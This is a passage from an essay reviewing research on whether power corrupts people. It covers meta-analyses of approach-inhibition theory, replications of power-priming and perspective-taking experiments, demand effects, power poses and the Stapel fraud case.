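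The approach effects were larger than the inhibition effects, meaning that power was more closely connected with pursuing rewards than with ignoring threats. This is not clear evidence against the idea that power works by reducing inhibition, because Sabey and colleagues classify disinhibited behaviour as an approach outcome. If someone speaks up in a meeting only because they no longer fear the consequences, their behaviour counts as approach even though it results from reduced inhibition.

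Sabey and colleagues also found that power was connected with behaviour through attention, thought and emotion, but mostly through emotion. People with power reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it reported more fear, nervousness and distress. These findings favour Keltner's account over those of Fiske and of Magee and Smith, in which power affects behaviour mainly by changing attention and thinking. They also count against Guinote's attempt to explain power's effects more by goals than by good feeling.

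It is weaker evidence about causes. In a survey that asks about power and mood at the same time, cheerful people may rate themselves as more powerful because of their mood. Emotion may also look more important than thought because researchers can measure it more reliably. A short questionnaire measures happiness fairly well, but tests of attention are often noisy, and noise makes a real connection look smaller. To establish which comes first, researchers would have to assign power at random, change people's mood separately, and see whether power stops affecting behaviour once the mood it produces is removed.

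The size of the meta-analysis doesn't solve these problems. Adding more surveys makes the estimate of an association more precise but doesn't show what caused it. If journals have mostly published experiments that found the predicted effect, pooling them gives a precise estimate that is too high.

### Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, began with conflicting findings. Some studies found the links the theory predicts between power and unethical behaviour, speaking up or helping, and others contradicted them. Wei and Jiao collected 154 papers published between 2003 and 2023, 63 of them in Chinese, with 245 samples and 261 effect sizes.

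Wei and Jiao report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Power had an average correlation of 0.17 with approach behaviour and −0.11 with inhibited behaviour, or 0.20 and −0.14 after correction for unreliable measurement. Both averages are in the direction that Keltner and colleagues predicted, and the approach effect is again larger. The two meta-analyses cover research from the same two decades and probably include many of the same studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

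The results also varied widely. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation between power and approach behaviour lies between −0.14 and 0.51 in 80% of settings, so in some settings people with more power are less likely to behave in the predicted way.

Wei and Jiao's main explanation is the difference between having power and feeling powerful. Approach behaviour had a corrected correlation of 0.23 with felt power but only 0.09 with actual position, such as rank in an organisation or a chief executive's control of a company. The correlation between position and felt power was 0.42, so many people in high positions did not feel especially powerful. Once Wei and Jiao accounted for felt power, position had no significant connection with approach behaviour.

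This matters for Acton, who was writing about popes and kings, not about how powerful they felt. But researchers often used different methods to study felt power and position. The preprint of Wei and Jiao's *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2024) counts recall primes and role-play as felt power. That group therefore includes many laboratory experiments, which may have hinted to participants how they were expected to behave, as well as surveys in which people described their own power and behaviour. Much of the research on position used job titles or company records. The effect of position may look weaker partly because these methods are less likely to exaggerate it.

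Wei and Jiao also found that people in higher positions behaved in a slightly more inhibited way, which the theory does not predict. This link was clearer once they allowed for how powerful people felt. They suggest that people who don't realise how powerful they are behave like people without power. A simpler explanation may be that managers help people because it is part of their job, since Wei and Jiao counted helping, donating and leaders' self-sacrifice as inhibited behaviour. The finding is fragile because it comes from only five samples with 2,708 people. The published table also gives it an average of 0.09 and an 80% range from 0.16 to 0.55, which can't both be right.

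Culture explained some of the remaining variation. Wei and Jiao used an index of power distance, which is how far people in a country accept unequal power. The United States scores 40 on it and China 80. They estimated that the correlation between felt power and approach behaviour would be about 0.16 higher in China than in the United States. A newer version of the index gave the same pattern, but the result was only just statistically significant.

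To check for publication bias, they looked for signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. They also calculated how many unpublished studies with no effect would make each result non-significant. Most results passed easily, but the ones for helping and for position and inhibition did not. For helping, 139 such studies would be enough, fewer than the 215 required by the usual rule of thumb. Even a pass is limited reassurance, because this test checks whether an effect might be zero, not how much selective publishing has inflated it.

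### Bold behaviour and corrupt behaviour

A study can support approach-inhibition theory even if nobody in it does anything wrong, because the approach behaviour that the theory links to power can be good or bad. In Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis, it includes suggesting improvements, sharing knowledge, innovating and ethical leadership, as well as lying, aggression and corruption. An employee who starts to speak up about safety problems after becoming a manager fits the theory as well as one who starts to steal.

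Wei and Jiao did separate the two kinds. Power had a correlation of 0.18 with acceptable approach behaviour (0.21 after correction) and 0.11 with harmful approach behaviour (0.19 after correction). The correction raises the figure for harmful behaviour unusually far, so it is safer to treat 0.11 and 0.19 as a range, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. If one person with more power and one with less were picked at random, the more powerful one would behave worse 56% to 61% of the time.

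That is the closest either meta-analysis comes to an estimate for corruption, but it is still not very close. The harmful category includes competition and excessive company takeovers as well as cheating and bribery. It also mixes experiments with surveys, so selection and opportunity could explain part of the association. The association varies so much that the spread Wei and Jiao report implies power would go with lower levels of harmful behaviour in about a quarter of settings.

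Helping is also hard to use as a test of the theory, because both less helping and more helping can count as support. Wei and Jiao classify helping as inhibited behaviour, so the theory predicts that powerful people will help less. Sabey describes more helping by powerful people as an example of power amplifying behaviour, which also supports the theory. Keltner and colleagues could defend both readings, because a subordinate who helps out of fear should stop once promoted, while someone who helps out of kindness should help more. But unless researchers measure people's reasons for helping before giving them power, almost any result will fit the theory.

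Sabey's summary is that power magnifies the tendencies people already have. He compares it to caffeine and advises companies to choose people with good tendencies, or train them, before giving them power. The theory does predict that powerful people will act more in line with their own traits. But the finding that both helping and aggression increase with power does not establish his claim. The same people might do more of both, or some jobs might call for help and others for aggression.

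The view that power magnifies traits also makes a stronger prediction than the view that it releases restraints. If power only removes the fear of punishment, a manager who never wanted to steal should be just as honest after promotion. If power magnifies traits, that manager should become more honest, and dishonest managers should become less honest.

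## Does power make people worse at seeing how others see things?

Fiske's theory and Magee and Smith's theory both imply that powerful people understand others less well because they need them less. If so, some abuse of power comes from a failure to understand other people. For example, a manager who cancels everyone's leave may not foresee how the staff will take it. The best-known evidence is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), which reports four experiments by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee and colleagues.

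A person can understand others without caring about them, and a swindler benefits from doing so. *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* (Woltin, Corneille and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes perspective-taking, which includes accurately inferring what others think or feel, from empathic concern, which includes compassion.

### The four experiments

In the first experiment, 57 students did a task designed to make them feel powerful or powerless. Galinsky's team then asked each of them to draw a capital E on their own forehead. Some drew it so that a person facing them could read it, while others drew it from their own point of view, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. The team took this self-oriented E as a sign that the student had not thought about how the letter would look to someone else.

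In the high-power group, 8 of 24 students (33%) drew the self-oriented E, compared with 4 of 33 (12%) in the low-power group. By Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, a result at least that unusual would turn up about one time in ten if power had no effect. If just two of the eight had drawn the letter the other way round, the high-power figure would have been 25%. The task also measures only what people do spontaneously. Students who drew the self-oriented E could presumably have drawn it for a reader if asked.

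The next experiment tested whether powerful people forget that others don't know what they know. Forty-two students did a high-power or low-power recall prime. They later read about a bad dinner with a colleague at a restaurant the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend did not know how the dinner had gone. The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was.

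The high-power group gave an average rating of 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. The difference is large (*d* = 0.77), although the interval runs from 0.12 to 1.41. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that the high-power students had relied too much on their own knowledge. To test whether power instead makes people quicker to suspect sarcasm, the team also ran a reversed version of the scenario. High-power students again made less allowance for what the other person did not know.

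In the last experiment, 70 students tried to identify the emotions in pictures of faces. The high-power group averaged 4.54 mistakes and the control group 3.11. Of the four experiments, this one is the closest to a test of ability, because each face has a right answer.

It is also the only study that compared powerful students with a neutral group. The others compared high power with low power, so they can't show whether power made people worse at taking another's view or powerlessness made them better at it. This matters for Acton's claim because if subordinates have to study other people unusually closely, a promotion may only bring them back to normal.

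### What the replications tested

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the sarcastic-message experiment as one of ten studies in *Many Labs 3*. They recruited students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada and an online sample, and consulted two of the original researchers, Galinsky and Ena Inesi. Among 2,969 people, those who wrote about having power gave an average rating of 3.75, and those who wrote about lacking it gave an average of 3.80. The effect size was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Even at the top of that interval, a randomly chosen person from the low-power group would give a higher rating than one from the high-power group only about 53% of the time.

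The averages also suggest that the original result came from unusual ratings by the low-power students, who averaged 4.84. The high-power students of 2006 gave almost the same average rating as both groups in the replication. With only about twenty people in each group, a few trusting students could have produced the 4.84 by chance.

Participants in the replication did up to ten tasks in one sitting, which might have weakened a delicate effect, but they were evidently paying enough attention to produce some results. They showed a strong Stroop effect (*d* = 0.88), meaning that they were slower to name the colour of a word such as "red" when it appeared in another colour. Ebersole and colleagues also found that power did not matter more for people who wrote longer essays. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that the outcome depends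 on how easily people recall the episode, an objection that applies to recall primes in general.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the E experiment directly in person and in modified form online, with American and British participants. Results leaned in the predicted direction in the online American sample but not in the other two. Their poster abstract gives no sample sizes.

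They report an overall odds ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. In 2006, the odds of a self-oriented E were about 3.6 times as high in the high-power group as in the low-power group. The new interval excludes an effect that large, but not a much smaller one, in either direction.

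| Original experiment | Result in 2006 | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: E on the forehead | Self-oriented E: 33% with high power, 12% with low | Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk: odds ratio 0.85 (0.55 to 1.33) |
| Experiment 2a: sarcastic message | *d* = 0.77 | Ebersole and colleagues: *d* = 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |
| Experiment 2b: reversed message | High-power group again made less allowance for others' knowledge | No known direct replication |
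| Experiment 3: emotions in faces | 4.54 errors with high power, 3.11 in the control group | No known direct replication |

FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 2006 paper, *Many Labs 3*, and marks that replication as failed. Yet researchers still rely on the idea. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, lists poorer understanding of other people's emotions among the effects of power. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026) bases its first hypothesis partly on the view that making people feel powerful impairs perspective-taking.

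The *Many Labs 3* result is strong evidence that writing a short essay about power does not change how people interpret the restaurant message. It is much weaker evidence about how power affects someone who has run a company for ten years. Studies that don't use the essay task are more useful for that question.

### Listening to a stranger's troubles

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, used real conversations. First, 118 students filled in a questionnaire about how much power they felt they had in their relationships. Each then talked with a stranger of the same sex, and both described something that had caused them great suffering in the past five years. The most common subjects were death or serious illness and trouble in a close relationship. Afterwards, the students rated their own feelings and guessed their partner's.

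Listeners who felt less powerful reported more distress and compassion when the speaker was more distressed. The standardised slopes were 0.36 for distress and 0.31 for compassion, where 0 would mean no relationship with the speaker's distress. For listeners who felt more powerful, the slopes were −0.02 and −0.19, and neither differed reliably from zero. Independent raters judged the stories told to these more powerful listeners to be more intense, so milder stories do not explain the difference.

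The listeners who felt powerful seemed to notice the speaker's distress about as well as the others did. The correlation between the speaker's distress and the listener's guess about it was 0.22 for the more powerful half and 0.24 for the less powerful half. But the listeners who felt powerful were less interested in getting to know their partners, and the speakers felt less connected to them. Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that powerful people respond less to suffering because they are less motivated to connect with the person, not because they fail to notice it.

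Recordings of the listeners' heartbeats fit this, but they are weaker evidence. The more distressed the speaker was, the more powerful listeners' heart rates varied with their breathing. Such an increase can be a sign that people are calming themselves, and someone who calms down in response to another person's distress must have registered it at some level.

However, the evidence about motive has gaps. Both correlations are low, so neither half read their partners well, and with only about 59 people in each half, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between them. A separate test of whether power reduced accuracy pointed in that direction, but the result was not statistically significant. The students also answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so some may have lost interest in their partner because they had felt little compassion, rather than the other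 way round.

Van Kleef and colleagues did not assign power to participants in this study either. They acknowledge that people who feel powerful may already have good social networks, and so have less reason to befriend a stranger.

Woltin's team did assign feelings of power, by having 36 men complete fragments of words related either to power, such as "po_er", or to powerlessness. The men then rated how well statements about feeling sympathy for others described them. The high-power group averaged 3.47 on a five-point scale and the low-power group 3.89, a difference of about 0.8 in *d*. Woltin and colleagues report a second result as significant, from 41 people who were primed with a recall task, but this is inconsistent with their printed averages and spreads, which imply a *d* of about 0.34, too small to be significant with so few people.

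A much larger replication by Cummins (2025), reported in FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, compared 136 people in a powerful condition with 129 in a powerless one and found no significant difference. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as 0.8, but it could have missed a small one.

Some newer work does find that powerful people respond with less empathy to other people's pain. Luo and Schnall (2023) report this result from five studies in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, though the effect varied with participants' personality traits.

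### A hand squeezing a ball

The evidence for a change in the brain comes mainly from *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014). When people watch someone perform an action, parts of the brain they would use to perform it become more active. Researchers call this motor resonance. Obhi told the Rubin Museum in an interview that, in earlier studies, people who felt powerful hardly imitated people with less power. His team wanted to know whether brain activity differed in the same way.

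The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes an experiment in which participants recalled an experience of having power, an experience of lacking it, or something neutral. They then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. The researchers used magnetic pulses to measure how readily the part of the brain that controls movement responded. This response to seeing someone else move, called motor resonance, was lower in the high-power group than in the low-power group.

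This could mean that powerful people simulate others less, but it is weak evidence that they empathize less. Nobody in the video was suffering, and participants did not have to work out what anyone thought or wanted. A weaker response to a moving hand may only mean that the high-power participants found the video less interesting. The experiment also used the recall prime, so it does not separately support the essays used in 2006.

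No direct replication seems to have appeared. When the study came out, The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reported that scientists wanted someone to repeat it with more people. *On power and its corrupting effects* nevertheless says that motor resonance falls as people accumulate power, although nobody in the experiment gained power and the three groups differed only in what they had written about.

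Even if the result holds, the weaker response may come from not trying, rather than from power damaging a mental ability. Inzlicht told The Varsity that everyone has the mental equipment for empathy, and that using it depends on motivation.

### Studies in which powerful people were more accurate

In *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* (2009), Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall found the opposite of Galinsky's result. Participants with high power were better than those with low power at judging other people correctly, which is what the researchers meant by interpersonal sensitivity. One of their methods for making people feel powerful was the set of word fragments that Woltin's team later borrowed and found to be followed by less concern for others. The two findings are compatible if understanding people and caring about them are separate,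 although Cummins's replication makes the finding about concern doubtful.

Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu (2015) then pooled the research on accuracy in a meta-analysis. They included several kinds of high position: power assigned in experiments, a dominant personality, and socioeconomic status, which depends on factors such as income and education. They also separated studies that used a standard test from those in which people judged someone they were talking to.

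In the standard tests, people of higher socioeconomic status were better at interpreting others, and people assigned a higher position were better at remembering what others had said. Neither result directly shows that power helps someone read emotions. Well-educated people may simply do better on tests, and a boss can remember a complaint without understanding why it matters.

People whose dominance was responsible and empathic judged others more accurately, while those whose dominance was selfish and aggressive judged them less accurately, so a dominant personality had no overall connection with accuracy. If power simply made people worse at judging others, it would not produce this difference.

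In live conversations, people assigned a higher position were less accurate at judging others, as Galinsky's account predicts. But Hall and colleagues doubt this result because of problems with the methods. Accuracy in a live conversation depends on the person being judged as well as the judge. If a nervous subordinate hides every sign of annoyance, even an attentive boss will score badly. To measure the boss's skill, researchers would need powerful and powerless people to judge the same recordings.

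The answer can also depend on what a person has to judge. In Sara Snodgrass's studies of bosses and subordinates, subordinates were better than bosses at judging what the other person thought of them. Bosses were better at judging the other person's self-image. A manager may therefore understand an employee's insecurities fairly well but not realize that the employee considers the manager a bully.

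The meta-analysis is not independent of the 2009 research, because Schmid Mast and Hall worked on both. Its pooled data include their earlier results and Galinsky's 2006 paper. Still, it covers far more evidence than either, and it does not show a general loss of accuracy among powerful people.

### Unable or unwilling?

Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013) define empathic accuracy as correctly assessing another person's feelings and thoughts. People can score badly on it because they can't do it or because they don't try. A powerful person who has a good reason to be accurate should do well if power only removes the motive, but should go on misreading others if power removes the ability.

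The clearest test would be to give some people power at random, offer half the participants a reward for accuracy, and have them all judge the same recordings. None of the experiments described here did this. The existing evidence fits a lack of motive better than a lack of ability, because powerful people do not perform consistently worse on tests of accuracy, and because those in Van Kleef's conversations reacted less to distress they could apparently detect. The face experiment is the best evidence for a lack of ability, but it offered no reward for accuracy, so its high-power students may have made more mistakes because they were less careful.

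Powerful people's interests also seem to affect what they pay attention to. *Are the powerful really blind to the feelings of others?* (2016) proposes that people attend to emotions that bear on their position in a hierarchy. Anger can signal an attack, so a leader who fears losing power has reason to watch for it. In work that Van Kleef and colleagues cite, powerful people in conflicts reacted to an opponent's emotions selectively, when doing so could further their own goals.

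Feenstra and colleagues (2021) found that studies have concentrated on how powerful people attend to people with little power, or to others in general. Much of this research would therefore miss the attention that powerful people pay to their rivals. For example, a minister may overlook a secretary's distress but be an excellent judge of a rival's mood.

A missing motive could arise in two ways. Power might make people care less about others, which would be transformation. Or they might never have cared much, and have paid attention as juniors only because they needed people's goodwill, which would be disclosure. Stéphane Côté, Michael Kraus and colleagues (2011) provide some support for disclosure in *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy*, which reports that power strengthened the connection between being inclined to help others and reading them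 accurately.

If the manager who cancels everyone's leave cannot imagine how staff will react, a frank conversation or a course in perspective-taking might help. A manager who knows how they will react and does not care has nothing to learn from the conversation, and may even use that knowledge to cancel leave when they are least likely to resist. That manager needs a reason to take their reaction into account, such as a bonus that falls when staff resign.

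## How much of the evidence from power primes and power poses holds up?

The sarcastic-message experiment is one of hundreds that only reminded people of power. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) reports that primes, including both role-play and recall essays, made up 54% of the manipulations in a review of 399 experiments up to 2015.

Studies of people who already hold power are much rarer. Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues (2022), in *Rival or comrade?*, collected 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. Researchers manipulated power in 82% of them, using primes, assigned roles or other methods, and measured the power people already had in only about one in six. If primes don't work, a large share of the evidence is invalid, but this doesn't affect the experiments that gave people real control.

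### Essays and lottery tickets

Khademi's team compared the recall prime with a small amount of real power, using a final sample of about 1,630 people recruited online. Some wrote the usual essay about having or lacking power. The researchers put the others in groups of seven, where a randomly chosen allocator divided five lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched and had no say. Each ticket gave a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar. The researchers never mentioned power in the instructions, and they compared allocators with observers, who received the same pay.

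Half of the participants then answered a question about how powerful they felt. Researchers often add this question to check that a prime has worked, but participants can guess from it what the study is about.

All participants then did three tests of risk-taking. In one, they rated their own willingness to take risks from 1 to 7. The other two involved money. In one of these, they inflated ten balloons on a screen, earning points for each puff but losing a balloon's points if it burst. In the other, they chose repeatedly between a 50% chance of $7 and a safe sum that rose from nothing to $4.75.

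At the end of the study, Khademi's team asked participants what it was testing. They picked one of 18 possible relationships, with a ten-cent bonus for the right one, and then said which direction they thought it ran. Of those who had written essays, 39% correctly guessed the hypothesis that power increases risk-taking, compared with 20% of those in the ticket groups. On an earlier open question, without the list or bonus, 11% and 3% did so, respectively.

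| Source of power | Asked how powerful they felt? | Right answer from the list | Right answer to the open question | Effect of power on self-rated risk-taking (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | No | 7% | 0.5% | +0.05 |
| Lottery tickets | Yes | 32% | 5% | +0.20 |
| Essay | No | 33% | 10% | +0.25 |
| Essay | Yes | 46% | 12% | +0.18 |

Someone guessing at random from the list would pick the right relationship about 6% of the time, so the 7% in the first row may be little more than luck. Asking one question about feeling powerful raised that figure to 32%, about as high as the essay did. Researchers who give people real power can therefore still reveal their purpose by asking how powerful they feel.

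Khademi and colleagues treat the figures from the list as an upper bound. By the time participants saw the list, they had done three tests of risk-taking in a row, and the list and the bonus encouraged them to work out an answer. Some may not have suspected anything while making their choices.

### Did the hints change anyone's behaviour?

People who guess a hypothesis do not necessarily act on it. Across all conditions, participants with power rated themselves 0.17 points more willing to take risks (*d* of about 0.10). When money was at stake, the effects were about 0.02 on the balloon task and 0.01 on the lottery choices.

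The estimates are not precise enough to show that power changes what people say about themselves but not what they do. The interval for the self-ratings runs from just above zero to 0.20, and the one for the balloons from −0.08 to 0.12, so the true effect could be the same small number in both. The experiment does show that neither kind of power had more than a slight effect on risk-taking with money, and the allocators, who had real power, were no bolder than the people who had only written about it.

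Khademi and colleagues found no reliable differences among the four figures in the table's last column, each of which has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Power made the least difference where the fewest people guessed the hypothesis, which looks a little like a demand effect. But a further analysis, which tested directly whether power had more effect where more people could guess the hypothesis, found no evidence that it did.

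Khademi and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that hints are harmless. They point out that some participants who guess a hypothesis may go along with it while others deliberately defy it, and researchers cannot predict which will happen. That is a good reason to choose methods that hide a study's purpose, but it is not evidence that hints produced the earlier findings. This experiment could hardly have provided such evidence, because it found almost no effect of power for hints to explain.

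The ticket task also cannot detect corruption, because allocators were not allowed to keep any tickets. Khademi's team made this rule so that allocators would not start the risk tests richer than observers.

### The missing comparison group

Even when a prime works, researchers can misjudge which group it changed if they have no neutral group for comparison. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) sorted 399 studies from 153 articles by design. In 257 studies (64%), researchers compared only high-power and low-power groups. Only 68 (17%) included high-power, low-power and neutral groups.

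Suppose that participants divide $10 with a stranger. Those who have recalled having power keep $6.50 on average, and those who have recalled lacking it keep $5.50. The headline would probably be that power makes people selfish. Whether it does depends on what people who had recalled neither would have kept:

| A neutral group would keep | What power did | What powerlessness did |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | Made people keep $1 more | Nothing |
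| $6.00 | Made people keep 50 cents more | Made people keep 50 cents less |
| $6.50 | Nothing | Made people keep $1 less |
| $7.00 | Made people keep 50 cents less | Made people keep $1.50 less |

In the last row, power makes people more generous, even though the powerful group still keeps more than the powerless one.

When studies compared high-power and low-power groups without a neutral group, researchers seldom interpreted the difference cautiously. Schaerer and colleagues reviewed their explanations and found that researchers attributed the difference to high power in 52.5% of cases, to low power in 6.2%, and to both equally in 28%.

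The powerless group can easily account for half the gap. In a pretest for the ticket experiment, Khademi's team had people write an essay and then rate how powerful they felt. People who wrote about having power averaged 5.16 out of 7, those who wrote about a trip to the grocery store averaged 3.94, and those who wrote about lacking power averaged 2.56. Writing about lacking power therefore shifted ratings slightly further from the neutral group's average than writing about having power did. In the main experiment, however, the team compared the two power essays only with each other, so its essay results have the same weakness.

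High and low power can also have the same effect. Schaerer and colleagues suggest that any unequal relationship encourages people on both sides to think about what they can get out of it. In their two experiments, people with low power took less action than people with high power but were just as likely to treat others as tools. If both groups treat others as tools more than equals do, researchers who compare only these groups will find no difference and may conclude that power is harmless.

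The difference between the rows of the table affects what an organisation should do about corruption. If power makes people selfish, it should watch its managers. But if powerlessness makes people unusually accommodating, it should find out what its junior staff are afraid of, because its managers may be behaving as they would among equals.

### Golf putts and reputations

*Many Labs 3* found an effect of 0.03 for a well-known result of the recall prime, originally reported as 0.77. Something similar happened to Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich's 2012 finding that people who had recalled having power were much better at golf putting (*d* = 0.71) and darts (*d* = 0.73). Their confidence interval for golf ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the true effect could have been negligible or very large.

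Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice and added two online tests in which people traced a drawing in mirror image. Across 603 people, the effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22. Combining these results with the original ones gave an effect of 0.19, with an interval that only just excludes zero. A modest effect remains possible, although the two small original studies raise that average.

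The golf experiments measured putting rather than corruption, but they are useful for judging the essay task. In the first, raters who did not know which group a student belonged to scored the essays for how much power the writer had. The power essays averaged 5.43 out of 8 and the control essays 1.25. The students also rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, and these ratings averaged 3.53 out of 5 in the power group and 3.27 in the control group. The essays therefore passed the usual check easily even though the two groups barely differed in how much in charge they remembered feeling, which supports Sturm and Antonakis's criticism of that check. In the second golf experiment, the students' ratings differed clearly, but the effect on putting was still uncertain.

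*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* (Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, 2023) bears more directly on corruption. The disclosure explanation requires power to remove restraints, and fear of a bad reputation is one restraint it might remove. Imada and colleagues predicted that people who felt powerful would care less about what others thought of them, and that those who felt powerless would care more. They registered these predictions in advance and ran three studies of about 300 people each, all with a neutral group.

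The first two studies could not test the prediction because their primes did not make people feel more powerful. Students who wrote about having power felt no more powerful than students who wrote about an ordinary conversation. They may have rushed, since half of them spent less than two minutes and 20 seconds reading the instructions, remembering an event and describing it. Imada's team also gave British adults the word fragments that Schmid Mast's team had developed, but this prime made no difference to how powerful they felt either.

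In the third study, Imada's team had people answer detailed questions about the event they recalled, and asked how powerful they felt at that moment, not in general. This time, recalling power did raise the sense of power, by about 0.4 in *d*. It did not reduce concern for reputation, which averaged 5.10 out of 7 in the high-power group and 5.00 in the neutral group. The interval for that difference rules out a reduction of more than about 0.2 in *d*. The low-power essay still did not make people feel less powerful, so the prediction that feeling less powerful increases concern for reputation remains untested.

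Imada and colleagues think it would be premature to conclude that power has no effect on concern for reputation. Some participants may have thought of power as a responsibility. People may also stop worrying about their reputation only when those around them cannot punish them, and writing about a time when they had power does not protect them from gossip or punishment. This second point seems right, and it limits what any prime can show about restraint.

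A 2025 replication by Cummins fits the same pattern, finding no significant effect of feeling powerful on concern for others. None of these retests measured stealing or cheating. But the large effects that made recall primes popular have mostly come from small samples, so the effects that haven't been retested may be no more reliable than those that have.

### Power poses

The most famous attempt to make people feel powerful used poses rather than memories. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that briefly holding a pose that takes up a lot of space changed people's hormone levels and made them more willing to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with a large sample. According to Khademi and colleagues, neither this study nor later work found any effect on the stress hormone cortisol or on risk-taking, although people did say they felt more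 powerful. In 2016, Carney said she no longer believed in the effect.

*Expansive and Contractive Postures and Movement* later pooled 73 experiments and found reliable differences in feelings and behaviour between people in expansive poses and people in contracted ones, such as a slump. Compared with a neutral posture, the expansive pose made almost no difference (0.06, on a scale that reads like *d*), while the contracted pose made a moderate one (0.45). The effect therefore seems to come mostly from the contracted poses, which experiments without a neutral group could not show.

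Studies of power posing therefore provide little evidence about whether power corrupts. The person holding the pose controls nothing that others want, and the studies usually measure moods, hormones and small gambles, none of which harms anyone or breaks a rule. The failure of power posing isn't evidence against Acton, and success wouldn't have supported him either.

### The defenders' replies

Researchers who use the recall prime have answered these criticisms mainly by arguing that it works under the right conditions. Lammers and colleagues tested whether it depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. In the experiment that supports them best, they asked 202 people for either two or eight examples of having or lacking power. Among people asked for two examples, which are easy to think of, those who recalled having power felt far more confident than those who recalled lacking it (*d*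 = 1.03). Among people asked for eight, the difference almost disappeared (*d* = 0.11).

Lammers and colleagues also used this result to argue against demand effects. People who have to give eight examples spend longer thinking about power, so they should guess the study's purpose more easily, yet they showed the smaller effect. The argument is clever but not conclusive, because someone who has described two occasions of having power already has the main clue, and describing six more may mostly add irritation. Unlike Khademi's team, Lammers and colleagues also did not ask participants what they thought the study was about.

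Other experiments by Lammers and colleagues make ease of recall a less convincing explanation for failed replications. In one, 146 people said how quickly they would leave their home if the landlord asked them to. In another, 100 people judged whether it was acceptable to speed when late for an appointment. Most found the memory easy to recall, with average ratings above 5 out of 7, but power had no clear overall effect in either experiment. An effect appeared only among people who found recall almost effortless, rating its ease at around 6.5. The researchers acknowledge that those people may differ in other ways, such as having more power in their real lives. In Imada's third study, the effect of recalling power on reputation was not significant at any level of ease.

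A second reply is that replicators change details that matter. Lammers and colleagues noted that Ranehill's participants held their poses for three minutes instead of one, which might have made them feel awkward rather than powerful. This is possible, but an effect that disappears when a pose lasts two minutes longer would be little use in predicting how people behave over years in office.

Repeated exposure to power primes does not explain all the problems with them, although defenders could also argue that people who have written the same essay many times may no longer respond to it. Khademi and colleagues cite a survey of workers on the online platform they used, in which 41% said they encountered tasks like the power essay at least weekly. In their own experiment, a quarter of the essay writers had done such a task before. With those people excluded, 37% of essay writers still guessed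 the hypothesis, compared with 19% in the ticket groups, so experience does not explain why the hypothesis was easier to guess from the essay. Repeated exposure online also cannot explain the golf results, which came from students putting in a laboratory. If it did make primes ineffective, it would also cast doubt on the evidence for ease of recall, because Lammers and colleagues recruited everyone from the same platform.

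### The hypocrisy study and Diederik Stapel

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), a priming paper by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky, bears more directly on corruption than any of these. It tests whether powerful people hold others to rules that they break themselves. A year later, Stapel, a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, was found to have been inventing data for years.

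Diederik Stapel's usual method of fraud, as Callaway describes in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*, was to design an experiment with a colleague or student, offer to have the data collected elsewhere, and return some weeks later with a file of made-up data. Levelt, who chaired the investigation, later counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in another 10. Journals had withdrawn 58 of his papers when Retraction Watch published *Diederik Stapel now has 58 retractions*.

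Stapel co-authored several papers on power, so it matters who collected the data. Lammers, his former doctoral student, told Callaway that he had collected all the data in his dissertation himself, and the investigators noted in their interim report that the dissertation was not under suspicion. *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (Univers, 2011) quotes Lammers as saying that he had gathered or personally overseen the data for every article on his university page, and had left off one he was unsure of. A later statement, reproduced in the online reading notes *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, says that the committee cleared all his work on power. The paper that did contain false data was about racism in legal decisions.

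There is no good reason to treat the hypocrisy study as fraudulent, although the statement that the committee cleared it comes from one of its authors. Even with honest data, its result may be unreliable, because the study has the weaknesses common to research of its period.

"Power Increases Hypocrisy" reported five experiments. In the first, powerful participants condemned cheating more strongly than powerless ones did, but also cheated more. In the next three, powerful participants judged other people's offences more harshly than their own. The fifth varied whether participants' power was legitimate. Those with illegitimate power judged themselves more harshly than they judged others, which suggests that feeling entitled to power matters more than having it.

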